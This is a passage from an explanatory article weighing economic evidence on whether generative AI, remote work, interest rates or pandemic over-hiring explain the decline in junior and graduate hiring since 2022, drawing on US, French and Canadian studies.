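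From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. It then started to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. When the researchers instead measured from each firm's first integrator advertisement, junior employment was about 8 percent lower after eight quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing, with no change in trend after 2022. "Junior" refers to the level of the job rather than to age or education, so these are not figures for recent graduates. Among juniors who had been to university, employment fell most for those from mid-ranking institutions.

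Slower hiring caused most of the decline, as in the Stanford study. Departures of junior staff fell at adopters relative to other firms, but hiring fell by more. Adopters also promoted slightly more juniors, but too few to explain much of the decline.

A 9 percent decline at firms with 16 percent of employment comes to less than 1.5 percent of all junior jobs in the sample. Some people the adopters didn't hire may also have found work at other firms. The effect could therefore be real but barely show in national employment figures.

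Hosseini and Lichtinger also offer an explanation of how AI can help beginners the most and still reduce the number of beginners a firm wants. It makes them faster and takes over some of their simpler tasks. But it may let them take on tasks that used to require senior staff, which would give firms a reason to want more of them.

To test this, the researchers compared the tasks listed in job advertisements before and after ChatGPT's release. Tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, although the result is only marginally significant. They found no such change in advertisements for senior jobs, and no sign that senior tasks were moving to juniors. So far, there is little support for the hope that AI will let beginners do more advanced work.

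The timing is harder to explain. Junior employment at companies that adopted generative AI began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the software could do much less than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation, because it is cheaper not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. They point out that mentions of AI on companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, but they can't test this explanation directly.

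Ellis's account of graduate recruiting partly supports the idea that ChatGPT led firms that adopted AI to hire fewer juniors. A hiring team may hesitate to commit to someone if it can't tell what AI will be able to do in six months. But Ellis also said that companies often decide how many graduates to hire a year or more ahead, which makes such a fast response to ChatGPT surprising. Another shock that hit these firms at the same time could have started the decline. The researchers found no evidence that rising interest rates hurt juniors more at firms that adopted AI, but that doesn't rule out other shocks.

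If firms did act on expectations, some may have expected too much, as Klarna apparently did. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the decline in junior jobs could then be temporary. A recovery would help people who were looking for their first job in 2023 less, because early-career earnings strongly influence later earnings.

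## Other explanations for weak graduate hiring

David Deming, a Harvard economist, thinks junior hiring started to fall too early for AI to be the cause. He told Gaines (2026), for *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, that the decline seems to have begun about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few employers can have anticipated ChatGPT that spring, so Hosseini and Lichtinger's suggestion that firms cut hiring in anticipation doesn't explain the early decline.

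Other researchers date the decline similarly. *What is really happening to jobs*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers on hiring in AI-exposed occupations. Both found that this hiring began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out.

The Stanford payroll researchers accept part of this. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that once they controlled for firm-wide changes in hiring, the decline among young workers in exposed jobs became notable only in 2024. They thought other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. So something else may have cut junior hiring in 2022, and AI may have kept it low from 2024, when the software was much better and more firms used it. The SIEPR review also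 finds a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024.

But the 2024 date comes from the estimates with firm-level controls, and those estimates became weaker when the team improved its data in August. The case for a later AI effect is therefore less secure than it looked in February.

### Remote work

Deming suspects remote work instead. Beginners need training, which is harder to give to someone at home, and a company that hires remotely can choose experienced people from all over the country.

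The most detailed case for this explanation is *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), by Natalia Emanuel of the New York Fed with Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while among more experienced graduates it fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent.

The three economists separated occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, from those they can't, such as mechanical engineering. They then compared graduates aged 18 to 28 with older graduates in each group. In the remote-friendly occupations, young graduates' unemployment rate rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while older graduates' rate fell marginally. In the other occupations, young graduates fell behind in 2020 but soon caught up.

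The economists estimated that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, many of whom work in jobs that can be done remotely. The age differences persisted when they held AI exposure constant. They found a similar pattern among people without degrees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

They also had records from a Fortune 500 company, where people who sat near their colleagues received more feedback and mentoring. Young workers lost the most when they were apart from their team. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and more once they reopened, but it kept choosing experienced people for teams spread over several places. This is good evidence that distance matters, because a general slump would presumably have affected both kinds of team. But it's only one company, and, as a reader commented under the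 analysis, its software engineers may not resemble people in finance or consulting.

The 64 percent is a rough estimate of remote work's share of a small rise. On these averages, unemployment among young graduates rose by about 0.6 percentage points, so remote work would account for roughly 0.4 points. The calculation also stops in 2024, when the Stanford researchers think AI began to matter. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6 percent in March 2026, up from 3.6 percent in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026). Those figures are for single months and a slightly different age group, but they suggest that much of the rise came after the period the calculation covers. Emanuel and her co-authors say AI may play a larger role in future.

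The two explanations are also hard to separate, because people can do many of the most AI-exposed jobs from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only two remote-friendly occupations in the least exposed fifth. To test rival causes, they compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026. They then repeated the comparison while accounting for other differences between the occupations:

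| What the economists accounted for | How far the most exposed fifth fell behind |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | 17.3 points |
| Share of job ads offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

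Remote work therefore explains little of the gap in these data. The economists also looked separately at occupations that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Even among these, employment of young people grew more slowly in the jobs more exposed to AI.

Researchers at the London School of Economics studied new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that remote work had a clearer effect than AI on early-career hiring, according to NPR's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026). When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the London team's method as closely as they could to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. Brynjolfsson's team thinks differences in the data explain the disagreement. The London team used online professional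 profiles and job ads, and defined juniors by role rather than age.

Remote work and generative AI could also both be contributing to weak graduate hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

### Interest rates and pandemic over-hiring

When interest rates rise, borrowing costs more and companies postpone expansion. They can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, so young people lose opportunities first. The timing fits, since the Federal Reserve began raising rates two months before the decline that Deming describes. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, called the diagnosis in the Stanford payroll study flawed. Their argument may be right even though Google sells AI and has an interest in the answer.

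The main reply is that rising rates should have hurt other jobs more. Construction is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI, and in general, occupations more sensitive to rates tend to be less exposed to AI. In the table, accounting for interest rates hardly changes the gap. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, and doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. It could easily miss how the 2022 increases affected graduate recruitment at a software company.

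Pandemic over-hiring is a related explanation. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, since people could keep doing office work while restaurants were closed. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level, relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, which were over by about November 2022, only reversed the boom and could be the early decline that Deming noticed. The other 17 points took it well below its pre-pandemic level, which is hard to explain as a correction unless firms overcorrected for more than three years.

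The Stanford researchers also repeated their analysis without technology firms, and separately without computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious. The results barely changed. These tests are also evidence against blaming a 2022 tax change, which stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately and may have discouraged them from hiring programmers.

Brynjolfsson answered his critics in June 2026, in Lichtenberg's *'It's not going away'* (2026), saying, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." His team's data, which by then ran to April, showed that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 and by about 4 percent a year since.

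The widening gap is good evidence against a temporary cause such as interest rates, but not against a permanent one such as remote work. Suppose a firm hires 25 graduates a year and counts them as young for four years, so it has 100 young employees. If it permanently cuts its intake to 20 in 2022, it will have 95 after one year, 90 after two, 85 after three and 80 after four, so that single decision will keep widening the gap until 2026. If the firm instead returns to 25 hires after two years because interest rates are falling, the number will stop at 90 and later recover.

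The August paper by Brynjolfsson's team shows that the gap roughly halves when the economists account for education. Brynjolfsson had sounded more certain in June, when he told Lichtenberg that the effect held however one analyzed the data.

### More graduates, and worse schooling

The Economic Policy Institute points to a growing share of young graduates seeking work. Their employment hasn't kept up, so their unemployment rate has risen faster than the overall rate. This can happen without any employer cutting back. If 95 of 100 graduates in the labor force have jobs and five more start looking, unemployment rises from 5 percent to 9.5 percent even though the same 95 are working.

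A larger supply of graduates helps explain why those such as Erin Torres send out so many applications, but not why fewer young people work in jobs exposed to AI, since more applicants should make those jobs easier to fill.

The institute also compared young graduates with young people who have no four-year degree. Graduates' occupations are much more exposed to AI, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen more among graduates. This is a strong argument against blaming AI for the whole slump, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because a graduate who settles for a job in a café counts as employed. Less educated workers aren't all safe from AI either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment fell in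 the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

Recent graduates may also have learned less because the pandemic disrupted their education, which would give employers a reason to avoid them, especially for jobs that need a degree. This could be why accounting for education shrinks the gap from about 18 points to 9. But if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, it should also do the most damage in jobs that need a degree, so accounting for education would remove part of AI's effect too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as a range. The decline in jobs that few graduates do suggests that poor schooling can't be the whole explanation.

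### Evidence from France and Canada

The French evidence resembles the Stanford results. The Banque de France published *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, on October 8, 2026. The paper studies permanent contracts, the most secure kind of job in France. It combines administrative records of hires and contract endings from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms about their use of AI.

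Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The drop in the exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and financial analysts, amounted to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

Contract endings also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Hiring may therefore have dropped partly because firms that lost fewer people needed fewer replacements. Workers, in turn, may be staying because they see few openings elsewhere. The French study found slower hiring but no clear sign of displacement, since total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

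Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) noted that the more a job lends itself to remote work, the easier it is to automate, so the French evidence doesn't settle the argument about remote work either.

Statistics Canada was more skeptical in November 2026, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, so something broader must be holding it back. A broad decline can still hide an additional AI effect. In the French figures, for example, hiring also fell in the least exposed jobs, but by much less than in more exposed ones.

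### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US produced the largest American estimate of missing jobs in a November 2026 report, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to people employers never hired, rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

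The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. It also includes jobs missing for any reason, whether AI, remote work or interest rates.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies themselves blamed on AI, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month. Even if all the jobs lost were white-collar and none have been refilled, they would make up only about a seventh of the Burning Glass gap.

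Unemployment doesn't show an obvious AI effect either. The SIEPR review found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Ben Casselman reviewed the evidence for the Times on November 6, 2026, and found it mixed.

### Why the data disagree

Of these sources, only companies' stated reasons for layoffs identify a cause, but companies have motives for blaming AI. A chief executive would rather tell investors about new technology than admit to hiring too many people in 2021. SIEPR's economists think some layoffs attributed to AI reflect pandemic over-hiring or a wish to free up cash for AI investments, and DG Trésor, the French Treasury, also says firms sometimes use AI as a cover. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

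Unlike layoff counts, employer surveys can also cover hiring. The New York Fed (2026) found that layoffs due to AI remained uncommon. Some firms had scaled back hiring because of AI, while others had added workers to help use it. In Census Bureau data cited in the SIEPR review, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. But managers may not know how many people they would have hired without AI. Household surveys don't fill this gap, because they record who is looking for work but not why employers haven't hired them.

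Job postings show what employers are looking for, often before anyone starts work, but they don't measure hiring. Generative AI has made ads easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers now post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. The number of postings could therefore hold steady while hiring falls.

Payroll records can distinguish slower hiring from a rise in departures, but they don't show why a firm left a position empty. Researchers have to infer the cause by comparing occupations, but the occupations exposed to AI also tend to be office jobs that require a degree and that people can do from home.

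Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't partly avoids this problem. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that if AI were replacing beginners, the firms that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. Gaines reports that Humlum cited a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce research company. In the study, entry-level headcount at the firms that invested most in AI grew by 12 percent in the two years after adoption.

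Hosseini and Lichtinger found instead that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertises for people to install AI, whereas the Ramp study measures adoption by what a firm spends on it. Ramp's customers are also more likely than most firms to be technology companies. A fast-growing firm can afford both more software and more graduates, so its hiring may have risen despite AI rather than because of it.
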